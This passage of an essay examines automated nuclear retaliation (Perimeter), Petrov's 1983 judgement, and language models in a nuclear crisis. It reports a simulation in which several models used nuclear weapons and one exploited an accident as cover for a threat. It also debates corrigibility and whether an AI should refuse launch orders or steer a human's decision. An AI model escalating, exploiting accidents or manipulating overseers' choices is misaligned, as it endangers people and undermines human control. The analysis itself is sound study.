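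Lowther and McGiffin took the name "Dead Hand" from the Soviet retaliation system, formally called Perimeter. In most descriptions of that system, people have a larger role than the nickname implies. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, somebody first had to switch it on. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leaders, and if it could not, it transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

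Field describes three officers in the bunker whose job was to launch small rockets that would fly across the country and transmit the launch order to the remaining missiles. Lowther and McGiffin don't mention these officers in their 2024 account. In 2019 they quoted David Hoffman, who described the system as "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had given the order. These accounts may describe different stages or versions of the system. A retired Russian missile-forces general has said that the system still works and that Russia has improved it.

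The officers in the bunker would have been badly placed to act as Petrov did. They would have heard nothing from their leaders while the sensors indicated explosions, and they might have had no other information. Although they were formally humans in the loop, it is hard to see what they could have checked.

Yet Perimeter may have made a false alarm less dangerous. Lowther and McGiffin suggest that it gave Soviet leaders the confidence to ride out a first strike, because retaliation would follow even if they died. Leaders with that confidence have less reason to launch on a satellite warning. The automated system they want for the United States would not have this advantage. It would respond to its own assessment of incoming missiles and would not need to wait for an explosion, so a mistake like the one in 1983 could set it off.

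### Language models in a nuclear crisis

The third premise, that a machine would not have done what Petrov did, looks different for a language model, which can weigh reasons in words and does not need a rule for every case. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had three such models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

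Claude used nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. These figures include limited use of smaller, tactical weapons. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, once. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, a government that tested such a model only without deadlines could badly misjudge how it would behave when missiles appeared to be on the way.

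Accidents were the closest thing to false alarms in the game. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one, and only that model could tell that the result was unintended. This happened in 86 per cent of the games. Some models tried to exploit their own accidents. Claude, for example, reasoned that one might provide cover for the nuclear threat it was about to make. Accidents also turned two of GPT-5.2's already extreme moves into all-out war.

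Payne's results also give the deterrence objection some support. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the games without a deadline, and it lost all four that it played against the other models, which had learned that they could escalate safely. In two of the games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 destroyed Gemini just after Gemini had cited its habit of holding back. Gemini was wrong to treat restraint as weakness, and the same mistake could be made in a real crisis.

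Payne's game had no human players, so it doesn't show whether people would have behaved better. People launch nuclear weapons in war games too. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an experiment with military officers, officials and academics in which 11 to 21 per cent of the groups that could hack their opponent's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack in one scenario. But Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive.

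Payne's models played leaders trying to win, whereas Petrov had to judge whether a report was true. A fairer test would give a model a mixture of real and false warnings, with sensors that sometimes disagreed, and count how often it accepted a false warning or dismissed a real one. The cases would need to be unfamiliar, because a model trained on hundreds of articles about Petrov might recognise five missiles in September and repeat his conclusion that the alarm was false.

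### Should a machine be able to refuse?

If people admire Petrov and Arkhipov for saying no, perhaps a machine in the launch chain should be able to say no too. AI-safety researchers have often worried about the opposite problem, a machine that resists the people in charge of it. They call the property they want corrigibility. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines it as following a human overseer's instructions without influencing the overseer inappropriately. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid being shut down or properly corrected. Max Harms would go further and make corrigibility an AI's only goal, according to Robert Wilbin, who interviewed him in October 2025. Such an AI would be broadly obedient to humans.

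An obedient machine in charge of B-59's torpedo would have prepared it when Savitsky gave the order. A machine with its own judgement might have declined, but its designers would have to trust that judgement in every other situation, including when the machine had gone wrong and people needed to stop it.

A compromise is possible, because a machine can decline to do something without preventing others from doing it. It could refuse to transmit a launch order, explain why, and still let people switch it off and send the order themselves. It would meet Hudson's definition if it had no incentive to resist being switched off, though it would not be obedient in Harms's sense. The refusal would at least buy time, but it would also worry anyone who thinks deterrence requires certain retaliation.

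Petrov's conduct is easier for a machine to copy, since he reported a doubt and did not refuse an order. A machine that did the same and explained why would not be disobeying anyone.

Even giving advice can be difficult, as a thought experiment from AI-safety discussions shows. In it, Petrov has already decided not to report an attack when his AI assistant asks whether he needs help. He requests documentation on computer faults, but he has time to read only one introductory text. The AI can predict that he will warn his superiors if he reads text A but not if he reads text B. If it says that it cannot answer, the conversation will have unsettled him and he will warn them, so whatever the AI does determines his decision.

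One solution is for the AI to choose the text that Petrov would consider more accurate, useful and concise, without aiming for a particular decision. The objection is that an AI that ignores the outcome may help cause a nuclear war by following a procedure that sounds sensible. Another suggestion is to tell Petrov that the texts are inconclusive. If that is true, it is good advice, because it gives him useful information, whereas "I can't answer" would not.

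The first solution is better, despite the objection. An AI that picks the text to get a particular result has made the decision itself, and Petrov would be in the loop only in name. If the AI's prediction or values were wrong, he could no longer catch the mistake.
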